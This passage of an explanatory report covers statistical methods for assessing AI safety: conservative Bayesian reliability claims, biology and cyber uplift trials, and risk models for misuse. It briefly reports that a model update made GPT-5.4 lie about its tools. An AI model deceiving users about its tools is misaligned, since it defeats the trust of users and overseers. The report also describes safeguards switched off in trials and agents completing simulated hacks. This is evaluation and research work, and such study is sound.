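with z chosen to make it as large as possible. For 99% confidence in 10⁻⁵, the bound falls from 10⁻² to 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ after 100 clean tests and to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ after 1,000. So few tests can achieve this only because the assessor was already 99% confident. The bound also never falls below y, however long the testing continues, because the assessor never stated any belief about lower values.

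### The Sizewell B reactor

Regulators assessed Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. It had two emergency shutdown systems, a primary one that ran on software and a simpler secondary one that used only hardware. The original requirement for the software was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues report that the evidence included the quality of the development process, testing and analysis of the code, but that nuclear experts couldn't agree it supported this figure with enough confidence.

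Engineers then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant. They found that a pfd of 10⁻³ for the software would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the hardware system. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ on qualitative evidence and licensed the reactor before statistical testing supported the figure. That testing matches the 5,000-demand plan Littlewood and Wright describe.

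At one stage, the argument seems to have been that people were reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴, so 10⁻³ was cautious enough to treat as the true value. By the formula above, this requires 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. Nobody had said how confident the assessors were, or how confident the regulator needed to be. With 95% confidence, the bound would have been about 5%, but 21 tests on representative demands without a failure would have brought it below 10⁻³. An assessor who really was 95% confident could therefore have justified 10⁻³ with very little statistical testing.

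### The worst prior for a confidence claim

Regulators often want to know how confident they can be that the failure rate is below a limit p, rather than a single probability of failure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out the worst case for this kind of claim, using driverless cars as their example. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, the engineers' target. The assessor also sets a lower limit on the rate, because tyres and engines sometimes fail even if the software is perfect.

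A system with failure probability x passes n tests without a failure with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, so the worst prior after a clean run follows in two steps:

1. The probability θ belongs to systems with a rate of ε or lower. Those with a rate of exactly ε are the least likely to pass, so the worst prior puts all of θ there.
2. Any of the remaining 1 − θ that lay between ε and p would support the claim. The worst prior therefore puts it just above p, where a system breaks the limit but has the best chance of passing anyway.

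Bayes' rule then gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

When there are no failures, the theorem in the paper reduces to the same expression, without the lower limit. The formula also contains the likelihood ratio that Kaur uses for clean red-team results, with ε as the safe model's failure rate and p as the unsafe model's. It compares only two rates because that is the worst case.

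To reach a confidence of c, the number of clean tests must be at least

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)].

These are the numbers for 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, with an engineering target of 10⁻⁵:

| Prior confidence in the target (θ) | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 102,000 |
| 10% | 75,000 |
| 50% | 51,000 |
| 90% | 26,600 |
| 95% | 18,300 |
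| 99% | 0 |

The classical method needs about 46,000 tests, so prior knowledge reduces the number of tests only if θ is above about 61%. The target must also be well below the limit. If the target were 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵, an assessor with 90% confidence in it would need 48,000 tests. No amount of testing can support a limit below the target.

The pattern is the same for road deaths. The classical calculation in the RAND study requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. Zhao and colleagues set a target 100 times better than the human rate. If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the car meets that target, 69 million miles are enough, but at 10% confidence the car needs 476 million. The classical and Bayesian figures aren't strictly comparable, because only Bayesian confidence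 describes what the assessor should believe.

### When a cautious prior is optimistic

A prior that is the worst case for one question may be too favourable for another. Before testing, an assessor might have 90% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁵, and then see 1,000 tests without a failure. The prior that maximises the chance of failure on the next demand puts the remaining 10% of probability at a pfd of about 10⁻³. With that prior, the assessor would be 96% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. The worst-case prior for this second question puts the 10% just above 10⁻⁴, which lowers that confidence to 91%.

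The tests are much better at ruling out a system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000 than one with a pfd of 1 in 10,000. This is easy to overlook because 1 in 1,000 sounds more pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues found errors in both directions and warn that assessors need a separate proof for each kind of claim.

### After a failure

The lower limit on the rate starts to matter once the record contains failures. Suppose the table's assessor with 90% prior confidence sets this limit at 10⁻⁹ and then sees one failure. The number of tests needed, including the failed one, rises from 26,600 to about 139,000, while the classical number rises only from 46,000 to 66,000.

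The increase is so large because the belief that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ also allows it to be 10⁻⁹. A system with a rate that low would almost never have failed during the test, so the failure is strong evidence against the belief. In the driverless car example, one death raises the distance needed to support a limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles to 3.9 billion miles. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, the distance would be 1.15 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues assume the rate is at least 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. Raising that lower limit to 10⁻¹² would cut the distance from 3.9 billion miles to about 2.2 billion, so an assessor has to justify the choice of lower limit, which made no difference before the first death.

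The rule that Littlewood and Wright proposed for the reactor software counts a failure even after engineers have repaired the fault, but it too has a weakness. If the first failure comes after demand 2,033, the next test is shorter than the original one. They prefer a rule based on a prediction, such as a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. Both rules first require 4,602 demands without a failure, but under the second, every failure makes the next test longer. Even if the software fails on demand 4,602, it must then handle another 4,627 without failing.

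Both rules use a uniform prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, tested how much the second rule depends on it. They kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to a pfd below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. They then looked for the worst result among all priors that match those probabilities.

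| Failures so far | Total demands, rule based on a limit | Total demands, rule based on a prediction | Same prediction, worst prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

With no failures, the worst prior requires ten times as many demands as the uniform one. The uniform prior spreads its probability evenly up to a pfd of 1, so nearly all of it falls on systems that are likely to fail within a few hundred tests. The worst prior puts most of its probability on a pfd of about 2 in 10,000, and a system with that pfd has roughly a one in three chance of passing 4,602 tests. The uniform prior is therefore a strong and favourable assumption here, although people often choose it to express ignorance.

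Earlier researchers solved such problems one at a time. Salako and Muhammad give a general solution for predictions of this kind. In it, the worst prior puts all the probability of each range at a single point, so finding that prior means searching for a few numbers rather than over infinitely many distributions.

Their solution also shows when testing can't help. Suppose the assessor has stated only that the pfd is probably below some value. After a single failure, the worst-case chance of surviving future demands is zero, however many successes follow. This is because the stated belief would hold even if every system below that value were perfect, and the failure shows that this system isn't perfect. The belief also sets no limit on how unreliable the systems above that value could be. To avoid this result, the assessor needs evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

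### New versions and new places

An AI developer that replaces its model every 60 days would like to reuse the old model's test results. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a second belief, a confidence φ that the new version fails no more often than the old one. The same mathematics covers a car that moves to another city. If the old version passed n₁ tests and the new one has passed n₂, the worst-case confidence that the new version's failure rate is below p is G / (G + B + D), where

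- G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n₁ + n₂), for the case where both versions meet the target;
- B = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n₁ + n₂), for the case where both are just too bad; and
- D = (1 − φ)(1 − l)^(n₁) × (1 − p)^(n₂), for the case where the old version was as good as the lower limit l allows and the new one is just too bad.

Tests of the old version do almost nothing to rule out the last case. Suppose the old version passed the 26,600 tests that it needed with 90% prior confidence. The new version then needs this many clean tests of its own:

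| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | Clean tests of the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99.9% | 1,500 |
| 99% | 10,000 |
| 95% | 24,000 |
| 90% | 31,700 |

When φ is 95%, the old results reduce the testing needed by about a tenth. When φ is 90%, the new version needs more tests than if the assessor had ignored the old results and started with 90% confidence that the new version met the target. Confidence that it meets the target is a stronger belief than φ, which only compares the two versions. The testing needed in the car example also depends heavily on the company's confidence. After 69 million miles without a death in one city, a company that is 99% confident the next city is no more dangerous needs about 19 million more miles there, while a company that is 80% confident needs about 170 million.

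An extremely good record for the old version can even lower confidence in the new one. Once the old version has passed enough tests to rule out the case where both versions are bad, further passes mainly raise the probability that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one isn't.

A φ of 99% is hard to justify for AI models without testing the new version, because an update can make some failures more common, as happened with GPT-5.4's lies about its tools. A record of steady improvement isn't enough to justify it either. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the falling rate at which human safety drivers had to take over from driverless cars. A trend across many updates doesn't show that the latest one was an improvement, and an error in that update won't affect the trend until the car fails. The rate also depends on the drivers, who may pay less attention as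 the car gets better.

### The probability of perfection

Some assessors would rather argue that a program has no dangerous faults at all. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compare this with an argument from failure rates. If π is the probability that the program is perfect, then

P(no failure in T uses) = π + (1 − π) × P(no failure in T uses, if it is faulty).

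The result can't be lower than π, however large T is. With a failure rate alone, the chance of survival falls towards zero as the uses accumulate:

| System | Uses over its life | Survival at a pfd of 10⁻³ | At 10⁻⁷ | At 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | 60 | 94% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| One type of airliner | 3.6 million | About 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| One model of car | 3 billion | About 0 | About 0 | 5% |

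A 90% probability of perfection would guarantee at least 90% in every row. No feasible test of the car's failure rate could give the same assurance.

Bertolino and Strigini think such a claim is plausible for a very simple, very carefully checked program, or for one specific kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. Even then, the assessor should know how often similar programs, checked in the same way, turned out to be free of faults, and nobody was collecting those statistics when they wrote. They also recommend realistic tests for software that its makers believe to be perfect. Their example is the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission and that one realistic test could have revealed.

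To represent a perfect system, one that never fails, the assessor sets ε to zero in the worst-case formula. Starting with 90% confidence that the system is perfect, the assessor needs 24,000 tests without a failure to reach 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁴. Starting with 90% confidence in a target of 10⁻⁵ instead, the assessor needs 26,600. More importantly, prior confidence in perfection lets the assessor support any limit above zero with enough failure-free tests. But a single failure permanently rules out perfection, and nobody can expect a large neural network to be perfect.

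### Tests that may not be independent

All these results assume that the outcome of one test doesn't affect the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt this assumption. Their model has two unknowns, the pfd and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals the pfd, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, successes and failures come in runs. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so a system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ would have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

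Let δ be the assessor's belief that results come in runs. If the assessor sees no chance of the opposite, that results alternate more than they would by chance, the worst-case confidence after n clean tests is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − δ)(1 − p)ⁿ + δ(1 − p)].

The last term doesn't shrink as n grows. With the usual target of 10⁻⁵, a limit of 10⁻⁴, 90% prior confidence and a δ of 1%, confidence peaks at 98.1% after about 44,000 clean tests and falls to 38% after 500,000.

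An assessor who already suspects that the test is faulty should trust it less when the results are too good. A system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁵ has less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 independent tests, but a clean run is almost certain if the inputs are all too easy or the grader misses the failures. Both problems occur when testing AI models. The assessor has to address the suspicion directly, for example by mixing in known failures to see whether the grader catches them.

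Small doubts about independence can have large effects. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 clean tests support a limit of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence if the tests are certain to be independent. Allowing a 0.35% chance that the results come in runs raises that limit to about 0.1, some 2,000 times higher. If the system might be perfect, more clean tests no longer reduce confidence, but they can't remove the doubt, and in the example with a δ of 1%, confidence would level off at 98.9%.

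A few failures can help, because they show that the test can produce both results. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after many more successes. In a companion paper, Salako and Zhao find the same rise and fall in confidence after clean tests when the assessor has a complete prior for the pfd and doubts only that the tests are independent. In that case, the simple calculation agrees with the cautious one at first but becomes too optimistic as clean tests accumulate.

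### Where the prior confidence comes from

The main objection to using this method on AI is that nobody can justify a value for θ. For conventional software, an assessor can point to a design, a check of the code against it, and the record of similar products. Assessors have little such evidence for a neural network. Zhao and colleagues accept that engineers can't yet prove such a design correct, and that more research is needed on how to support strong enough beliefs. If θ is a guess, the method ensures only that the assessor adds no further optimism to it.

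For modest claims, the objection matters less than it seems to. Cutting θ from 90% to 10% roughly triples the number of tests needed, from 26,600 to 75,000, and an AI developer can easily run the extra tests. In the same example, doubts about independence, or about whether a new version is as good as the last, weaken the claim more. But when the required rate is so low that the developer couldn't run enough tests even with θ at 90%, θ has to be very close to the final confidence, and almost the whole claim then depends on it.

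Zhao and colleagues suggest getting θ from a separate safety subsystem. A driverless car can have a simple monitor that brings it to a safe stop, and if the monitor doesn't use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The equivalent for a coding agent might be a fixed rule that stops it from deleting anything outside its own folder. An assessor could reasonably be very confident in such a rule, but only for the failures it blocks, and no simple rule can recognise every piece of bad medical advice. The monitor's record may not carry over to the next version of the main system, because that version may fail in ways the monitor handles less well.

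Past releases are the other possible source. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, eight successes in eight attempts would justify 90% confidence in the ninth. AI developers can check whether each release succeeded far more easily than aircraft makers can, because a large service has enough conversations in an hour to show that a model's failure rate is below 10⁻⁵, if somebody can grade them reliably. But the rule relies on a uniform prior, the kind of convenient assumption that CBI is meant to avoid, and it treats the releases as alike. It is most convincing for a minor update and a common, easily recognised failure. A clean record gives very little support for θ when the model has new abilities, or when the failure is a catastrophic one that no earlier model could have caused.

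## Uplift studies: measuring what AI adds to people's ability to cause harm

Some of the worst AI failures cause harm only if a person acts on them. For example, a chatbot's answer about a biological weapon does no damage unless somebody understands it and can carry it out. Uplift is how much more people can achieve with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers measure it by giving AI to some people and not to others, then comparing what they achieve.

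### Why a model's own score is not enough

A model can score higher or lower on a test than the people who use it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices access to several leading models. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with access to models scored 42.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with access to models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, although a few participants had found some of the test questions online.

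Neither figure is the uplift, because people can also find answers without AI. Anthropic argues that an assessor should compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative, which is the internet. If p₁ is the share of people who succeed with AI and p₀ the share who succeed without it, there are three common ways to state the result:

- difference = p₁ − p₀
- ratio = p₁ / p₀
- odds ratio = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

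A rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% is a difference of 5 percentage points, a ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.1. A rise from 40% to 80% has the same ratio, but the difference is 40 points and the odds ratio is 6. A harm estimate needs the difference, because that is the number of extra successes per attempt.

The best studies randomly assign people to work with or without AI. People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more determined than those who don't, and would then do better even if the AI were useless.

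### Design choices

Two careful trials of the same model can give very different results because of how the researchers set them up.

| Choice | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| Participants | Novices have the most to learn, but people with some training ask better questions and notice wrong answers |
| Comparison | An internet-only group shows what AI adds in total, while a group with an older model shows only what the new one adds |
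| Task | A written plan can score well and still fail in practice, and a task that is too hard or too easy gives both groups the same result |
| Time | A short trial can miss help that pays off over weeks |
| Safeguards | Switching them off shows what the model could contribute, and leaving them on shows what the public version contributes |
| Outcome | Full completion is closest to harm but rare, while partial progress is common but may lead nowhere |
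| Blinding | Assessors who know which people used AI may mark them differently |

Researchers can hide from the assessors which group each participant was in, but participants can tell whether they have a chatbot. Those without one may expect to do badly and try less hard, which would exaggerate the measured uplift.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public trial of novices in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen.

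The study randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The assessors received samples from both groups mixed together and did not know who had produced each one.

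The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
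| Pipetting (preliminary task) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| RNA measurement (extra task) | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate was 2.0% to 12.6% with AI and 2.8% to 14.5% without. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759, in a one-sided test for a benefit from AI). If AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

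The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant either. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's success rate in cell culture was significantly higher, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This evidence is weaker because excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created. Hong and colleagues also tested four secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. Four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

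Measures of partial progress favoured AI more consistently. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. AI seems to have helped people get started, even if they later got stuck.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio is 1.32, even though the AI group completed them less often. This estimate is higher than the raw results because it also draws on the tasks on which AI users did better, so it depends on the assumption that AI's effects on the different tasks are related.

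Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to see the models as less useful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. In molecular cloning, AI users made their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as the other group because the models often gave wrong answers.

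Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures, but were associated with a modest benefit.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The difference in completion rates was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to +6.9. If 66 of every 1,000 novices would complete the core tasks without AI, an increase of 6.9 points would add another 69. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI doubled the completion rate, or that AI lowered it.

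The trial does provide good evidence against a very large effect. The researchers planned it around completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, an increase of 21.6 points, far outside the interval. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. If either forecast had been right about the rate without AI, there would have been more successes and less uncertainty about the ratio.

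The formula for comparing two models' failure rates also gives the number of people a trial needs in each group, with 1.96 in place of 1.645 if the test is two-sided. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% with 80% power requires (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.0475 + 0.16) / 0.15², or about 72 people per group. A trial with 76 people per group can reliably detect a fourfold increase from 5%, but not a much smaller one.

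| Success rate without AI | Smallest increase that 76 per group can reliably detect | People per group needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | To about 12% | 2,300 |
| 5% | To about 20% | 430 |
| 20% | To about 40% | 80 |

If AI really doubled the rate from 5% to 10%, a trial with 76 people per group would have only about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference. Hong and colleagues similarly calculate that their own one-sided test had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds (a rise in the rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling.

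Researchers who want to reassure people should instead try to rule out an increase above a limit they chose in advance, as in the Swedish mammography trial. If AI makes no difference and 5% of people succeed with or without it, a trial would need about 235 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate with 95% confidence. That is three times the size of a trial that already took eight weeks of laboratory work. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a doubling may also be far too large an increase to accept.

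### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on tasks that people could do entirely at a computer. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology questions and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4.

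On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. Experts with internet access but no AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' advantage may come from having more time.

The design was also less strict than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each under one condition.

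AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, a long virology problem on which novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper in advance, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage because novices no longer needed a model to find the information. Part of the instructions was also missing, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

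On most of the tests, the novices would have scored higher by copying the best model's answer. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices assisted by models scored 25.3%. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, but they often lacked the knowledge to do it well. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

### Why both results can hold

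The two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer AI does not explain the larger effect. Safeguards do not explain it either, because the laboratory trial found a smaller effect even with the main filters switched off. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards.

A more likely reason is that a model can fully answer a written question, but in a laboratory a person still has to handle the equipment, notice when something has gone wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It adds that people with some university-level biology training may gain more than novices.

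The studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues scored each task separately, while Hong and colleagues' main outcome required the same person to succeed at virus production, molecular cloning and cell culture. In the AI group, 14 people succeeded at virus production and 12 at cloning, but only four completed all three tasks. In the internet group, nine succeeded at virus production and 14 at cloning, and five completed all three. The AI group's additional successes in virus production were not among people who had also succeeded at cloning.

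An assessor should therefore not multiply the chance of success in a laboratory by the 4.16 from the computer tasks. Even 3.4, the ratio of the accuracy rates, is above the upper end of Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task.

### Hacking, and how quickly results age

Hacking is done at a computer, so one might expect AI to help with it a lot. UK AISI commissioned a trial from RAND, which ran it from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

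Most of the differences were not significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so they provided little evidence about uplift. The models also refused some queries from half of the AI users, and 40% of those users needed three or more follow-ups. The uplift might have been larger with fewer refusals.

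RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, a coding agent, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using models available in April. The researchers used simple prompts that needed no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when programs froze.

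The second study had no human participants, but it can be roughly compared with the first, in which almost no one completed the harder attacks with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot. By April 2026, anyone who could install Claude Code could probably have completed them. Real targets may be harder because the challenges had no defenders, but the first study's main finding no longer described what novices could do with AI.

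In the first trial, people had to understand the chatbot's advice and act on it. An agent carries out the steps itself, so the user's lack of skill matters much less. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models alone often outperform the people using them is consistent with this. Laboratory work still needs people to carry it out, but Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with AI connected to automated laboratory equipment. Two new models also came out during their eight-week trial.

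A null result puts an upper limit on uplift only for the models, tools and users in the trial. Newer models are usually more capable, so the limit doesn't apply to them. A clear positive result stays valid longer, because if novices could do something with a 2025 model, they can probably still do it with a newer one, unless the developer has added safeguards that stop them.

Researchers can make trials easier to repeat. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience of such studies, describes standard task libraries and versioned test systems as emerging solutions. RAND could rerun its hacking challenges for the price of a meal, far less than another eight weeks in a laboratory would cost.

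### What small trials can offer

Developers want results before they release a model, so their own trials tend to be small and quick. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven AI companies to have run such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

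*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published uplift studies, lists Anthropic's uplift results as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's uplift findings contributed to its decision to apply stricter safety measures to Opus 4.

A ratio of scores can differ from a ratio of success rates. Suppose a plan has ten essential parts, and people get two right on average without AI and five with it. The ratio of scores is 2.5, but if nobody gets all ten right, neither group has produced a plan that would work. The score is still useful as a warning because it can rise well before anyone succeeds.

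*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an even smaller test of real laboratory skills. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to complete a common, harmless three-day task. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If four of the ten would have finished with or without AI, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. With groups of five, only a gap of four or more people would have been statistically significant.

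The pilot was more useful for learning how to run such a study. Staff helped participants who were stuck, which probably made the task too easy to show much difference. While preparing the study, the team tried an earlier version of ChatGPT that kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Users of o1 complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should describe how AI helps people instead of aiming for statistical significance, because people and tasks vary so much. Such descriptions can help a developer decide where to put safeguards, but they can't provide the p₁ and p₀ that a harm estimate needs.

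The researchers also recommend dividing the task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. Every participant would then count toward the success rate for each segment, so a small group would yield more data.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial of Beam, the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. An expert scored the plans.

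| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | 4 | 56 |

One person produced about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points, and without that person the group's mean would have been 1.1. Reflection AI accepts that the difference is not statistically significant and treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several. It also concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but the trial cannot show this because nobody worked without AI. The low scores are evidence that such novices rarely get far with Beam in five hours. But even if the ten were a random sample, up to 26% of such novices could score above 4 (95% upper confidence bound).

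Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 makes sense for the narrower question of whether releasing Beam gives people anything they could not already download. But this baseline changes with every release. If each of ten new models increased people's chance of success by 10% relative to the one before, every developer could call its own contribution small, even though the chance would rise 2.6-fold in total.

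### What is missing before a trial gives a harm rate

A trial measures success among people who are trying. To get from there to harm, an assessor also needs to know how many people would try and whether they could complete the remaining steps:

extra harms per year = (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × r,

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of people who would attempt it each year with and without AI, and r is the chance that a success in the tested part leads to harm.

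AI could increase harm by leading more people to attempt it, even if a trial correctly found no uplift. In a hypothetical example, 5% of people who try succeed with or without AI, but AI makes the project seem feasible, so the number who try rises from 10 a year to 20. The expected number of successes then doubles, from 0.5 a year to 1. Hong and colleagues could not have detected this effect, because they recruited both groups and paid them to attend. RAND's hacking trial found a hint of it. AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue.

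The success rates may not carry over to people who intend harm. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask them to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous process. Someone working in secret would have to do all of this themselves, which would lower their chance of success. But some would-be attackers have years of training, whereas the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

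An average can also hide the few people who matter most. If one novice in 1,000 had the talent and persistence to succeed with AI's help, a group of 77 would have only about a 7% chance of including such a person.

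## Risk models that turn capability scores into expected harm

Quantitative risk models put numbers on what an uplift trial leaves out, such as how often criminals try and what a success costs the victim. For deliberate misuse, the usual form is

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

The chance of success is also a product, because most attacks take several steps and fail if any one of them fails. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded:

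| Effect of AI | Chance that the attack succeeds | Expected harm compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 1 |
| One step rises to 75% | 9.4% | 1.5 times |
| All four steps rise to 75% | 31.6% | 5.1 times |
| All four rise to 75%, and attempts double | 31.6% | 10.1 times |

Small gains at every step produce a large gain overall, and small errors compound in the same way. An expert who overestimates the probability of each of nine steps by 10% will overstate the overall chance of success by a factor of 2.4. The effect of an improvement also depends on which step improves. Raising a step's probability from 90% to 100% increases the overall chance of success by only 11%, while raising one from 20% to 40% doubles it.

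### A baseline without AI

In December 2025, researchers led by SaferAI published a general method and a set of models that apply it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. An assessor picks scenarios, splits each into factors, and estimates those factors for a world without AI. The assessor then chooses a benchmark for each factor, asks experts how the factor would change as scores on it rise, and combines their answers in a simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states, and measures harm in dollars.

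One of the nine is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Groups of about ten criminals lock a company's files, steal copies and demand money. The victims have 75 to 250 employees. These are the estimates without AI:

| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | – |
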